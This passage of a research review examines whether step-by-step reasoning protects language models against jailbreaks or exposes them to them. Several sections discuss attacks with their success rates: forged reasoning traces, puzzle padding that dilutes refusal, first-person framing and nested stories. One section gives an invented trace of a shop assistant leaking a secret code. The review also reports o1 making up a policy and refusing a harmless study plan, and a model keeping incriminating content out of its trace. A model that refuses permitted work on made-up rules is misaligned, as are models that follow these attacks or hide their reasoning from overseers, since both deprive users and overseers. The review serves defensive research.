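o1 also did better on four sets of jailbreaks, and the improvement was especially large on StrongREJECT. For that test OpenAI used a demanding score, which measures how safe the model is against the most effective 10% of known jailbreak techniques for each request. A model that resists most techniques but reliably fails against a few gets a low score.

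The tutor test is the closest to the shop's discount code, since the user tries to trick the model into revealing something its instructions tell it to withhold. o1's improvement on this test is very large, but not all of it can be credited to reasoning, because OpenAI had also trained o1 on examples of conflicting messages to prioritize system messages over those from developers and users. o1 also did worse than GPT-4o when the trick came in a developer's message and was meant to make the model print a forbidden phrase, resisting 70% of the time compared with GPT-4o's 82%.

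### What later system cards report

These models are now two years old, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns against comparing its scores with those in older cards, because the policies, graders and test sets have changed. Comparisons within the card are more useful, and they show that Astra matched or beat its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on every safety evaluation. Astra was also less likely to refuse harmless requests or add judgmental warnings.

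For the jailbreak tests, OpenAI switched off the classifiers that surround the model in its products. Attacking models had written the prompts to break earlier GPT models, so those models' low scores were expected. Half of the prompts in each test came from an attacking model that OpenAI hadn't used to generate training data, and Astra's refusal rates were still high. OpenAI also ran attackers that adjusted their approach over several messages. In that test, a model passed only if it gave no unsafe help in any of the attacker's n attempts.

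OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Both models reason before they answer, so the presence of a reasoning trace can't explain the difference. OpenAI credits new robustness training. That training may improve how the model reasons in its trace, but it may equally help as any practice against attacks would, whether or not the model reasons first.

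Progress hasn't been steady. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, tested OpenAI's next flagship, a highly capable reasoning model, before its release in November 2026. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early variant with the biological classifiers switched off rarely refused requests in a narrow test about evading screening, which earlier models such as GPT-6 Astra had handled better. OpenAI learned of the problem from SecureBio and supplied an updated variant, which refused every request.

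### Safety Chain-of-Thought

A model trained by deliberative alignment has to recall the relevant rules on its own. In its trace for the drier version of the pyrotechnics question, o3 didn't do this and started with the engineering. Safety Chain-of-Thought trains the model to begin every reply, even to harmless questions, with the same short check, so the model doesn't have to choose when to check.

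In *Enhancing Model Defense Against Jailbreaks with Proactive Safety Reasoning*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) built the check in three steps. The model first summarizes what the user wants. It then states whether the request falls into any of eight harmful categories, such as violence or privacy violations, and explains why. Finally, it refuses or answers. The summary should remove a frame, because the model has to describe the request in its own words before judging it.

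The training data began with 4,994 short harmful requests. A language model rewrote these in slang and dialect, and added role-play, expert endorsements and other forms of persuasion. Yang and colleagues then added ordinary questions from a public collection of 15,000. In the examples built from these questions, the check finds no harm and the model's original answer follows. They fine-tuned two small chat models on this data, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, neither of them a reasoning model.

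The researchers tested 26 attacks and used a separate safety model as the judge. Without training the model, they also tried three wordings of a prompt that asked for a check. To see which components mattered, they trained one version without the reasoning and another without the rewritten requests. The table gives attack success rates for Mistral.

| Attack | Original model | Check in the prompt only | Full method | No reasoning | No rewritten requests |
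|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 45% | 0–1% | 0% | 3% | 0% |
| Role-play | 72% | 8–17% | 2% | 1% | 1% |
| Expert endorsement | 13% | 8–11% | 2% | 1% | 5% |
| Technical terms | 53% | 4–12% | 0% | 2% | 2% |
| Translation into French | 40% | 1–9% | 1% | 12% | 2% |
| Machine-found suffix | 89% | not tested | 38% | 88% | 50% |

The model trained without reasoning resisted role-play just as well as the one trained with it, so the drop in role-play's success rate from 72% to 2% is not strong evidence that reasoning helps a model resist role-play. On Llama, role-play succeeded 14% of the time before training, 1% after training without reasoning, and never after training with the full method. Reasoning made a clear difference for translated requests and machine-found suffixes, but hardly any for role-play, the attack that matters most for this report.

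The version without rewritten requests supports the view better. Its fine-tuning data contained no added role-play, yet role-play attacks succeeded only 1% of the time on Mistral and 3% on Llama. A model that had learned the check on plain requests apparently applied it to framed ones. But Yang and colleagues didn't report a model trained with neither the check nor the rewritten requests. Training on plain refusals of 5,000 direct requests might have been enough to stop the role-play attacks, in which case the check contributed nothing. The examples that guided the rewriting also came from SORRY-Bench, which supplied the role-play attacks, so the full method had an advantage on that test.

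The prompt-only results support the check. No training took place, so the instruction to consider safety must account for the whole fall from 72% to between 8% and 17%. It is less clear whether the model benefited from reasoning about the request or only from a reminder to be careful.

### Rewarding a model for noticing harm early

Yang and colleagues trained models to copy example checks. In Safety-Aware Reasoning Alignment (SARA), Zhou and colleagues instead let a model write its own traces and used reinforcement learning to reward it for recognizing harm early.

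For a harmful prompt, a judge reads the trace sentence by sentence and finds the first one that recognizes the harm and acts on it. A sentence that mentions the danger and then carries on helping doesn't count. If k sentences come before it, in a trace of N sentences, then

awareness = 1 − k/N

and awareness is 0 if no such sentence appears. A separate model scores the safety of the whole trace and of the answer, each from 0 to 1. The full reward is

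reward = ½ × (trace safety × awareness) + ½ × answer safety

For example, a 20-sentence trace might have a trace safety of 0.9 and be followed by a completely safe answer. If the model recognizes the harm after two sentences, awareness is 0.9 and the reward is about 0.91. If it recognizes the harm after 15, awareness is 0.25 and the reward falls to about 0.61. If it never recognizes the harm but refuses anyway, the reward is 0.5. Harmless prompts use a different formula, which gives a higher reward the less the model refuses.

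Zhou and colleagues trained on 1,000 harmful prompts and 1,000 harmless ones that models tend to refuse. They compared the method with RECAP, which uses the same kind of reinforcement learning but rewards only the safety of the final answer. The table gives results for an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. A "forged opening" means the attacker wrote the first words of the model's trace, which an ordinary chatbot user can't do.

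| Measure | Before training | Reward for answer only | SARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary harmful prompts: trace recognizes harm | 56.6% | 71.0% | 72.8% |
| Ordinary harmful prompts: safe answer | 79.8% | 98.8% | 95.4% |
| Forged opening: trace recognizes harm | 53.4% | 57.8% | 75.1% |
| Forged opening: safe answer | 87.9% | 99.4% | 97.4% |
| H-CoT, absent from training: safe answer | 16% | 50% | 52% |

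With SARA, the traces showed much better recognition of harm when the attacker had tampered with them. The answers were no safer than with the simpler reward, and on ordinary prompts they were slightly less safe. SARA therefore helps people who read a model's traces to find out what it is doing, but there is less reason to prefer it if the only goal is fewer harmful answers.

### Does the check guide the answer?

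A model can learn to write a safety check without relying on it, just as a student can learn to write out the working after getting the answer some other way. The check might then appear in every reasoning trace but have little influence on what follows.

One of Zhou and colleagues' variants comes close to testing this view directly. They trained a model with the awareness reward alone, which rewarded it for recognizing harm early but not for its answers. On ordinary harmful prompts, it recognized the harm in 71.4% of its traces, almost the same as the 71.0% for a model rewarded only for its answers. Yet 12.6% of its answers were unsafe, compared with 1.2% for the model rewarded only for its answers.

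A model can also answer safely without recognizing harm in its trace. With a forged opening, Google's Gemma 4 8B recognized harm in 52.1% of its traces, down from 89.1%, but the share of safe answers fell only from 99.4% to 97.4%. This weakens the idea that the trace keeps the answer safe. Zhou and colleagues also looked at activations, the numbers a model computes internally, in three other models. They found that activations for harmful and harmless prompts differed more clearly at the start of the answer than at the start of the reasoning. They suspect this is because training usually rewards only the answer.

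Pathmanathan and Huang found a related problem in models trained by an open version of deliberative alignment. They fine-tuned six small chat models on safety traces from seven reasoning models, then sampled eight replies to each harmful prompt in three test sets, one of them based on DAN personas. For many of the prompts whose first reply was unsafe, more than half of the replies were safe. The unsafe replies still contained the kind of reasoning the models had been trained on, so the models had learned it but did not consistently act on it.

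They traced the unsafe replies to the chat models they had started from. To do this, they measured how far fine-tuning had moved a model's predictions over the L tokens of a prompt and reply:

average divergence = (1/L) × Σ D(fine-tuned ‖ original)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two models' probabilities for every possible next token are identical. The average was lower for unsafe replies than for safe ones. When one of these models gave a harmful answer, its predictions were therefore closer to the original model's, as if the safety training had had less effect there.

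Pathmanathan and Huang turned this into a defense. A program picks the one of eight replies whose internal activations at the last token differ most from the original model's. This lowered attack success rates by an average of 28.2% on the DAN set, 31.3% on WildJailbreak and 35.4% on StrongREJECT, relative to taking a single reply. It also lowered scores in mathematics by 7.6% and in general knowledge by 11.4%, more than the "minimal" loss they describe. After a further round of reinforcement learning, the defense still lowered the three attack rates by 21.9%, 35.3% and 48.0%.

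A defender of deliberative alignment can fairly reply that these are small models, of at most 14 billion parameters, imitating other models' traces, while OpenAI trains a much larger reasoning model on traces from its own kind of model. The defender can also argue that the mismatch between trace and answer is a fault in the reward that can be corrected. SARA's combined reward partly corrects it. With forged openings, trace and answer agreed 66.8% of the time before training, 70.9% after training with the answer-only reward, and 85.3% after training with SARA's combined reward.

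Reading traces is becoming a less reliable way to check whether reasoning protects a model. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra had more control over what it wrote in its trace than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and was less likely to include incriminating information there. A safety check in Astra's trace is therefore weaker evidence about what produced the answer than the same check in an earlier model's trace.

### Frames that training didn't cover

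Soon after deliberative alignment appeared, Mowshowitz argued that o1's good scores on OpenAI's tests showed only that it could resist jailbreaks designed to beat models that didn't reason about rules. He said attackers would now start designing prompts with o1's reasoning traces in mind.

H-CoT is an attack of this kind that supplies forged reasoning, and the defenses have held up poorly against it. SARA raised the share of safe answers from 16% to 52% on the 8-billion-parameter model and from 16% to 56% on a 14-billion-parameter one. These are large gains on an attack absent from training, but nearly half of the attempts still succeeded. Training with the answer-only reward reached 50% and 56%, so the reward for early recognition added almost nothing. In their comparison, Zhou and colleagues included only one other unseen attack, which filled the prompt with 16 worked examples. They didn't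 test a story, persona or promised reward, so SARA's effect on reframing attacks is unknown.

OpenAI's tests with held-out attackers are a better answer to Mowshowitz, because those attackers targeted recent models that already reasoned. OpenAI describes the attackers in its multi-message test as quite different from the ones used in training, and Astra still did better than earlier models. OpenAI doesn't report how Astra did against each type of prompt, so its average could be good even if it is weak against fiction, for example.

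A more basic difficulty with restating a request is that the model has to do it correctly. The assistant asked for the scene with the clerk might summarize the request as "the customer wants a short story about a shop," find that stories about shops break no rules, and write the code into the dialogue. Safety Chain-of-Thought runs a check on every request, which guarantees that the model produces a summary but not that the summary omits the frame.

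### The cost to novelists and teachers

A novelist and an attacker can send the same prompt. If the model removes the story before judging the request, it also removes the novelist's reason for asking, and a harmless request may look harmful. Teachers who ask how a scam works so they can warn their students have the same problem.

However, a model doesn't have to refuse after restating the request. It can offer a safe alternative, such as the invented discount code. A model that only pattern-matches on the prompt would have trouble finding one, because it would need to know which part of the scene is the problem. Good reasoning could therefore reduce over-refusal as well as harmful answers, and OpenAI reports both improvements for o1 and Astra.

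Open models have had more mixed results. *STAR-1* (2025) describes an open adaptation of deliberative alignment. GPT-4o sorted instructions into eight safety categories, and DeepSeek-R1 wrote reasoning about each instruction, given the policy for its category. The policies drew on the published rules of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. The training set had about 1,000 examples. Zhou and colleagues tested STAR-1 alongside SARA on two distilled models. Each cell in the table gives the result for the 8-billion-parameter model first and the 14-billion-parameter model second.

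| Training | Safe answers to harmful prompts | Helpfulness on OR-Bench-hard | Helpfulness on XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.8 / 64.0 | 67.6 / 97.8 | 66.5 / 92.7 |
| STAR-1 | 80.8 / 67.0 | 49.9 / 90.2 | 60.9 / 87.3 |
| Reward for answer only | 98.8 / 96.6 | 67.0 / 99.6 | 76.0 / 93.0 |
| SARA | 95.4 / 95.0 | 91.2 / 96.8 | 88.0 / 93.8 |

Teaching a model to reason about harm doesn't have to make it over-refuse. OR-Bench-hard and XSTest test for over-refusal with harmless prompts that models tend to refuse. On the smaller model, STAR-1 lowered the OR-Bench-hard score by almost 18 points and raised safety by only one point, while SARA raised both safety and helpfulness. On the larger model, which hardly over-refused to begin with, SARA raised safety by 31 points and lowered the OR-Bench-hard score by one point.

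The comparison favors SARA, because half of its training prompts were harmless prompts chosen to provoke refusals, while STAR-1 used only its own data. But harmless training prompts weren't enough on their own to prevent needless refusals. SafePath, another method in the comparison, fine-tuned the models on the same 2,000 prompts as SARA, and the larger model's score on OR-Bench-hard fell from 97.8 to 66.1.

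Yang and colleagues' main results for Safety Chain-of-Thought don't include a test of over-refusal. They report small losses in general ability, such as a drop in Mistral's mathematics score from 49.5% to 47.0%, but school mathematics problems don't resemble harmful requests, so they are a poor test of over-refusal. When the researchers left ordinary questions out of training, the model learned to refuse everything and scored zero in mathematics and general knowledge. That model's attack success rates were nearly all 0%, among the best in the study. The finished method also makes every harmless answer a little slower, because the model does the safety check before answering.

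None of this directly measures how models respond to novelists. A typical XSTest question is how to kill a Python process, and to answer correctly a model only has to recognize that "kill" here means stopping a computer program. A thriller writer's request for a believable poisoning is much harder to handle, because some believable details would also help a poisoner.

Reasoning about rules can also produce refusals that have nothing to do with danger. OpenAI ran a monitor over the traces from 102,443 conversations and found 91 in which the model had made up a policy and withheld information to comply with it. In one published case, a user asked for help with a study plan for a university application in China. o1 reasoned that universities warn applicants against using AI, concluded that writing the plan would be a kind of academic doping, and refused in one sentence without giving the reason.

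## The view that step-by-step reasoning exposes a model

When o1 refused to help with the study plan, it made a mistake early in its trace, and the rest followed sensibly from that. According to the view that reasoning exposes a model, an early mistake can also lead a model to comply when it should refuse. If a model begins its trace by accepting that a request is only fiction, its later steps will tend to be sensible ones for writing good fiction.

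This follows from how a model writes. Each token of its trace depends on the prompt and on everything already in the trace. For a prompt x, trace steps t₁ to tₙ and an answer A,

P(t₁, …, tₙ, A | x) = P(t₁ | x) × P(t₂ | x, t₁) × … × P(A | x, t₁, …, tₙ)

If the model accepts the frame in t₁, that acceptance becomes part of the context for every later term. *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (2026) suggests that a model might, for example, accept that safety rules don't apply inside a story or a game. It would then have no reason to check the rules later.

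A longer trace gives a model more chances to notice the problem, but this protects it less if going along with the frame at one step makes the model less likely to reject it at the next. Suppose the model has a 10% chance of rejecting the frame at the first step. If the chance is the same at every step and independent of earlier steps, the model rejects the frame in a ten-step trace 65% of the time. If each step that goes along with the frame halves the chance of rejecting it at the next, the model rejects it about 19% of the time, whether the trace has ten steps or a thousand.

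These numbers are invented, but they also illustrate what evidence the exposure view needs. A model that answered immediately would have had a single 10% chance, so even the model that commits itself does better with a trace. Reasoning exposes a model only if it makes the model comply with requests it would otherwise have refused. Much of the evidence supports only the weaker claim that reasoning often fails to help.

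### An invented trace

The left column is a trace the shop's assistant might write when a customer asks for the scene with the whispered discount code.

| Trace | Where the assistant stands |
|---|---|
| The customer wants a short scene set in the shop. | It could reject the frame here, by noting that the customer would learn the code from the scene. |
| I'll make the dialogue as realistic as I can. | It has accepted the frame and turned it into a goal. |
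| A real clerk would know the code, so a made-up one would feel false. | It could still choose an invented code. |
| My instructions include the current code. | It could still notice that the same instructions tell it to keep the code from customers. |
| The clerk can say it in the last line. | The code will appear in the answer. |

No single step looks foolish. The assistant finds the right passage in its instructions, but it is looking for a line of dialogue, not a rule. The rest of the trace could stay much the same if the goal were instead to stay in character as the talkative clerk (a persona frame) or to earn the five-star review (a reward frame).

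### Whether the trace matters, and whether models recover

Using an invented trace assumes that what a model writes in its trace affects its answer. There was some reason to doubt this, since a model trained by Zhou and colleagues often identified harm in its trace and still gave unsafe answers. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) tested the assumption on four open reasoning models in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* They collected 1,946 harmful and borderline requests, sampled five traces per request from each model and five answers from each trace, and scored every answer from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance).

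Fixing the trace made the answers much more alike in all four models, which would not happen if a model had made its decision before the trace began. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the average standard deviation among answers from the same trace was only 0.003, so the outcome was nearly certain once the trace was written. This suggests that traces matter, but it doesn't favor either side, because a trace can also commit the model to refusing. On many requests, the models refused no matter which trace they wrote.

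The exposure view also depends on models being bad at abandoning a line of reasoning once they have started it. The best evidence comes from ordinary test questions. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) showed models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, a problem together with reasoning about a completely different one. Most of the models could identify that the reasoning didn't fit. But when the researchers placed the same reasoning at the start of the models' own traces, the models usually continued it. Across several kinds of unhelpful text, the largest drop in accuracy was 92%.

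The researchers read 30 failures by the largest model in which the misplaced text was short. In 28 of them, the model continued the wrong problem. In 29 of the 30, it had stopped at least once to reconsider, but only to check details within the wrong problem. In the shop example, the assistant might likewise check whether the clerk's line sounds natural without considering whether to write it at all.

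Prompting the models to look for mistakes made almost no difference. Ending the inserted text with a remark about thinking again helped more, but when that text solved the problem wrongly or solved a slightly different problem, accuracy still reached at most about half its usual level.

Yang, Lee and colleagues also ran a small jailbreak test with 200 HarmBench requests and ten short excuses for answering, one of which appealed to fiction. Larger distilled models resisted better than smaller ones when the excuse and the request were in the user's message, but the smallest models resisted best when both were in the trace. So a model that resists an excuse from a user may not resist the same excuse in its trace. An ordinary user can't write in the trace, so a story gets there only if the model repeats it. The researchers averaged the results for all ten excuses and gave no separate result for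 fiction.

### Commitment

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Path Drift in Large Reasoning Models*, use "path drift" for reasoning that moves away from a model's safety rules through steps that each look acceptable. The main trigger they identify is first-person commitment, wording that presents the task as the model's own project rather than a user's request. They argue that a model that treats the task as its own starts working out how to finish it and stops checking whether it should.

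All nine open reasoning models tested on 520 AdvBench requests refused less often when the wording was in the first person. First-person wording also lengthened the reasoning from an average of 9 steps to 17 and delayed the first step about safety from the third step to the ninth.

For three of the models, the researchers tried to undo the effect by inserting short remarks into the trace. One, at the start, was a note that the user was the one who wanted this. The other was a reminder to refuse anything that broke the safety guidelines. The table gives refusal rates.

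| Model | Third person | First person | First person, user noted | First person, reminder | First person, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 14B | 96.4% | 11.7% | 64.0% | 83.3% | 98.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 65.4% | 21.9% | 59.4% | 68.3% | 88.1% |
| MiMo-7B-RL | 81.5% | 30.8% | 71.7% | 76.5% | 89.8% |

The remark about the user is more interesting than the reminder to refuse, which predictably produces refusals. The remark doesn't mention safety, yet it restored most of the lost refusals in two of the models and more than half in the third. This suggests that whether a model refuses depends partly on whose task it takes the request to be. The result also gives the opposing view some support, since a single sentence in the trace was enough to bring back most of the refusals.

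The main weakness is that Huang and colleagues counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "sorry". In Zhang and colleagues' persona experiments, refusals fell similarly sharply, but harmful replies on AdvBench barely increased. The models Huang and colleagues tested could also have declined without using any of the listed phrases. Huang and colleagues used a separate classifier to judge harmfulness for their full attack, which succeeded 94% to 97% of the time on four distilled DeepSeek models. But that attack combined first-person wording with an overloaded prompt and a structured sequence of hints, so its results don't show the effect of commitment alone.

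They also report that models scored the word "harm" higher as a possible next token as the prompts hinted more strongly at harm. They take this as a sign of drift toward unsafe text, but a model about to write a warning would also become more likely to use the word.

Yamaguchi and colleagues have cleaner evidence, because they scored the content of the answers. They chose requests for which different traces led to opposite outcomes, then cut each trace at successive points and had the models rewrite the rest. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the first sentence often determined the outcome. For one request about identity theft, they forced the model to begin its trace with particular sentences and sampled 15 continuations of each. They then tried the same sentences on a Qwen model distilled from the same teacher. The scores are average compliance, from 0 to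 1.

| What the opening sentence described | Llama, 8B | Qwen, 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Someone asking the model about the crime | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| Someone asking a worrying question about the crime | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| The model trying to work out how a person might commit it | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| The model trying to work out how to teach someone to commit it | 0.18 | 0.58 |

Sentences that mean almost the same thing had surprisingly different effects, ranging from near-total compliance to near-total refusal. This mostly fits the idea of commitment, but the last row fits less well because its sentence is also in the first person and the Llama model usually refused after it. The grammar may matter less than what usually followed such openings in the traces the model learned from. A sentence about trying to work something out sounds like the start of a homework problem, and a model that has imitated many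 homework solutions may produce another one.

Unlike the other models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b settled on an outcome gradually over the whole trace, so it had more opportunities to change course. OpenAI trained it with deliberative alignment, while the others learned by imitation. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that imitation may teach a model to sound as if it is deliberating without teaching it to deliberate. They also point out that gpt-oss-20b is larger, so the training method may not be the reason for the difference. Whatever the reason, a model can write a trace without its first sentence committing it to a bad outcome.

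First-person wording also differs from a story frame. The invented trace about the discount code begins with what the customer wants, so a remark that the customer is the one asking would add little. The assistant leaves out the fact that the customer is really asking for the code.

### Dilution

Unlike commitment, which concerns the content of a model's trace, dilution concerns its length. Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* that a model becomes less likely to refuse as harmless reasoning accumulates between the request and the answer.

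The first experiment was a pilot on s1-32B, an open reasoning model, using 100 harmful requests from HarmBench. The model complied with 27% of them when the researchers cut its reasoning trace to a short placeholder, 51% when it reasoned normally, and 80% when the prompt encouraged it to reason for much longer. This supports the stronger claim, because the model refused less often as it reasoned more. But the pilot tested only one model, and a prompt that encourages long reasoning may also push the model toward completing the task.

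In the attack, another model wrote prompts that surrounded the forbidden request with a difficult, harmless puzzle, then revised them based on the target model's responses. The targets often reasoned for more than five minutes. The table compares the attack's success rates on 100 HarmBench requests with those of three earlier attacks on reasoning models.

| Target model | Mousetrap | H-CoT | AutoRAN | Chain-of-Thought Hijacking |
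|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44% | 60% | 69% | 99% |
| o4-mini | 25% | 65% | 47% | 94% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 60% | 66% | 61% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22% | 11% | 5% | 94% |

The result for Claude stands out because none of the earlier attacks had succeeded more than 22% of the time against it. The attack also succeeded on every request against four other reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1. All of these are 2025 models, and Zhao and colleagues told several major developers about the attack before publishing, so newer models may resist it better.

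To find out why it worked, the researchers looked inside Qwen3-14B, an open reasoning model. They averaged its activations on harmful instructions and on harmless ones, and took the difference as a "refusal direction":

v = (μ_harmful − μ_harmless) / ‖μ_harmful − μ_harmless‖

The refusal component of a prompt is R = h · v, where h is the model's activation at the last token it has read and v is the refusal direction. A large R means the model's internal state resembles its usual state when it reads something harmful. To check that the direction affects behavior, the researchers removed it from the activations, which raised the success rate of harmful requests from 11% to 91%. Adding it on harmless requests lowered compliance from 94% to 1%.

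They then held the puzzle and the request fixed and varied how much puzzle reasoning the trace contained, from 1,000 to 47,000 tokens. R fell as the trace grew, most clearly in the model's later layers, but barely changed for harmless requests. A smaller test on gpt-oss-20b, with traces of up to 8,000 tokens, showed a similar but weaker pattern.

Attention may explain this. When a model produces a token, it gives each earlier token a weight, which determines how much the model draws on that token. As the trace grew from 1,000 to 4,000 tokens, the ratio of attention on the harmful request to attention on the puzzle in the prompt fell from 0.190 to 0.158. The researchers also disabled the attention heads (small components that each assign their own weights) where this ratio fell most. This lowered R more than disabling random heads did.

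In the shop example, dilution would mean that the assistant works through a long seating plan for the staff party before it reaches the scene with the clerk. By then, the instruction to keep the code secret is thousands of tokens back, and most of the text the assistant has processed is about seating.

The internal measurements are good evidence that long, irrelevant reasoning can weaken the signal, but much weaker evidence that this explains success rates above 90%. The attention ratio fell by only about a sixth. The attack also disguised the request in the vocabulary of the puzzle and adjusted its prompts after seeing the replies, and either could account for much of the success. Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-5-mini at three reasoning-effort settings, and the attack succeeded 72% of the time at minimal, 76% at low and 68% at high. If longer reasoning were the main cause, the high setting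 should have been the most vulnerable, though the test used only 50 requests and the setting doesn't fix the exact length of the trace.

Some of the successes may also be mild. In one published example, the original request was about stopping a child laborer from talking to the police. GPT-5 replied with a scene in which a supervisor politely keeps a visiting inspector away from trade secrets. The scene mentions neither children nor the police.

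Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, found a different pattern. They trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's activations whether it would refuse, and applied it at every token of the reasoning trace. In poorly aligned reasoning models, the predicted chance of refusal rose and then stayed about as high as in well-aligned models through almost all of the reasoning. It then dropped sharply over the last few tokens, which close the trace and are nearly identical every time. Well-aligned models showed little or no drop.

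The signal survived the whole trace, so it was not gradually diluted. The two findings may still be compatible, because the hijacking experiments used traces about a puzzle, while Yin and colleagues mostly studied traces about the harmful request itself, which would keep the danger in view. A trace about a story falls in between, and neither experiment shows which pattern it would follow.

The sudden drop does support the exposure view in another way. When Yin and colleagues cut the reasoning short and forced the models to answer, the drop shrank and the models refused more often. Disabling about 3% of the attention heads brought attack success below 10% in poorly aligned models. These models seem to have detected the harm but failed to refuse, which could also explain why Zhou and colleagues found unsafe answers after traces that mentioned the danger.

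### Role confusion

A chatbot's input contains text from several sources, including the developer's instructions, the user's messages, web pages and the model's own reasoning. Hidden markers label the source of each passage. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell argue in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) that models largely ignore these markers and judge the source of a passage by how it sounds. They call this role confusion. It matters here because a reasoning model has learned to trust and act on its own reasoning.

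The researchers tested the idea by adding forged reasoning to the user's message. The forgery imitated the target model's own traces and concluded that the request was acceptable. They sent the StrongREJECT requests to six OpenAI models. Direct requests and standard jailbreaks succeeded at most 4% of the time. Forged reasoning succeeded about 60% of the time on average, with rates over 80% for o4-mini and the two gpt-oss models and between 17% and 52% for the three GPT-5 models.

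The success of the forged arguments depended far more on their style than on their content. Absurd justifications, such as one based on the color of the user's shirt, worked 60% of the time, compared with 63% for plausible ones. But when another model rephrased the forgeries to keep the argument and remove the typical style of a reasoning trace, success fell from 61% to 10%.

Ye and colleagues then measured how models represent the source of each token. They put identical passages of web text inside each kind of marker and trained a classifier to identify the marker from the model's activations. The passages were the same, so the classifier could learn only the effect of the markers. Its estimate of the probability that a token belongs to the model's own reasoning is called "CoTness":

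CoTness(t) = P(reasoning | hₜ)

where hₜ is the model's activation at token t. In a test conversation about gardening, the model's reasoning scored 85% with correct markers and 83% with no markers at all. When the researchers labeled the whole conversation as user text, the reasoning still scored 85%. In the jailbreak prompts, forged reasoning averaged 79%, which was higher than the model's real reasoning at 68%. The rephrased forgeries averaged 29%.

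The score also predicted which attacks would work. Across 626 attempts, the group with the lowest scores succeeded 9% of the time and the group with the highest scores 90%. Of the three proposed mechanisms, role confusion has the most convincing evidence, because changing the style while keeping the argument changed both the internal measurement and the behavior. The main limits are that the researchers could examine the internals of only four open models, and that rephrasing may have removed other features that made the forgeries effective.

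However, forging a model's reasoning is different from reframing a request. A customer who asks for a scene with a clerk hasn't written anything that sounds like the assistant's trace. To use role confusion, the customer would have to write the line about a made-up code feeling false and pass it off as the assistant's own. Role confusion might still help an ordinary story indirectly. If models accept even absurd claims that sound like their own reasoning, they may be just as uncritical of a bad premise that they wrote themselves after reading a story. This inference is reasonable, but the experiment didn't test it.

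### From puzzles and forgeries to stories, personas and rewards

*Narrative Paradoxes in LLM Inference* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of this view with a story frame. The attack places the request inside a story about a character and tells the model to analyze the story in stages. On AdvBench, it succeeded 96.2% of the time against DeepSeek-R1 and 96.4% against GPT-4o, which doesn't write a reasoning trace. It succeeded most often, 99.8% of the time, against GPT-3.5, a much older chat model. These results don't suggest that a reasoning trace made a model more vulnerable, although a difference would be hard to see with rates this close to 100%.

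Yang, Ma and colleagues measured a refusal direction much as Zhao and colleagues did, but at the last token of the prompt. The story prompts scored close to harmless prompts and well below other jailbreaks. The refusal signal was already weak before any reasoning trace could have begun, so dilution can explain little of that weakness. This result fits better with the older idea that safety training never covered requests of this kind.

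Another result from the study seems to give the exposure view more support. When the researchers removed the instruction to analyze the story in stages, the attack's success rate fell from 98% to 2% on GPT-4o, from 100% to 20% on DeepSeek-R1 and from 100% to 48% on Qwen3-14B. The story seems to have little effect unless the model reasons through it, and the two models that can reason without being told to remained somewhat vulnerable. But the staged instruction also includes the request for a plan, so the attack may have failed without it simply because the prompt no longer asked for anything harmful.

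A defense called IA, which constrains how a model reasons about a prompt, also had a large effect on some models. It cut the attack's success rate to 24.6% on DeepSeek-R1 and 13.9% on GPT-4o, but left it at 80.4% on Qwen3-235B. Redirecting a model's reasoning can therefore sometimes stop a story from leading it to a harmful answer, though IA is far from reliable.

Reasoning models don't appear consistently more vulnerable to simpler story frames either. In the same study, DeepInception, an attack that nests one story inside another, succeeded 56.2% of the time against DeepSeek-R1, 22.5% against GPT-4o and 81.5% against Vicuna-13B, an early chat model. Huang and colleagues tried DeepInception on distilled DeepSeek models and found success rates from 80% on the smallest to 21% on the largest. The choice of model clearly matters, but these models differ in more than reasoning. Isolating the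 effect of reasoning requires testing the same model with reasoning switched on and off.

Only one experiment has directly measured dilution with a persona. Zhao and colleagues repeated their test of trace length with harmful requests inside a simple DAN-style persona, and the refusal component again fell as the trace grew longer. The padding still came from a puzzle, so the result shows that a persona doesn't prevent dilution, but not that playing a character causes it.

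*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) reports that strengthening the refusal signal in a model under a role-play attack made it begin to refuse, but the reply then drifted back toward the harmful answer. The model was rebuilding the persona from its context as it wrote, which is what the exposure view would predict for a model that keeps reading its own in-character text. The attack succeeded 38% of the time when the researchers only strengthened refusal, 79.5% when they only suppressed the persona, and 17.5% when they did both. However, the persona signal opposed refusal only in models that don't use the transformer design, and nearly all leading chatbots are transformers.

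A long context can also weaken a frame. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) followed models with assigned personas through long conversations. At first they answered more harmful requests than the same models without a persona, but as the conversations went on they refused more and behaved more like the ordinary models. If a long context can dilute a safety instruction, it can presumably dilute a character description too. The study tested conversations rather than reasoning traces, but its result is a reason not to assume that more text always helps the attacker.

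A cleaner experiment would track the refusal signal through the trace for the same request with and without a frame. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) offers a suitable prompt design, pairing each harmful request with a harmless one that has the same topic, grammar and output format, and comparing both with and without the same role-play. Such pairs could help researchers tell whether a long in-character trace weakens refusal or only changes how the model writes.

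None of these studies tested a promised reward. On the exposure view, an offer will work if earning the reward becomes a goal for the model early in the trace, as earning the five-star review might for the shop's assistant. The closest evidence suggests otherwise in at least some cases, since some models in Meincke and colleagues' experiments detected flattery while still reasoning.

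## The view that training decides, and reasoning alone does not

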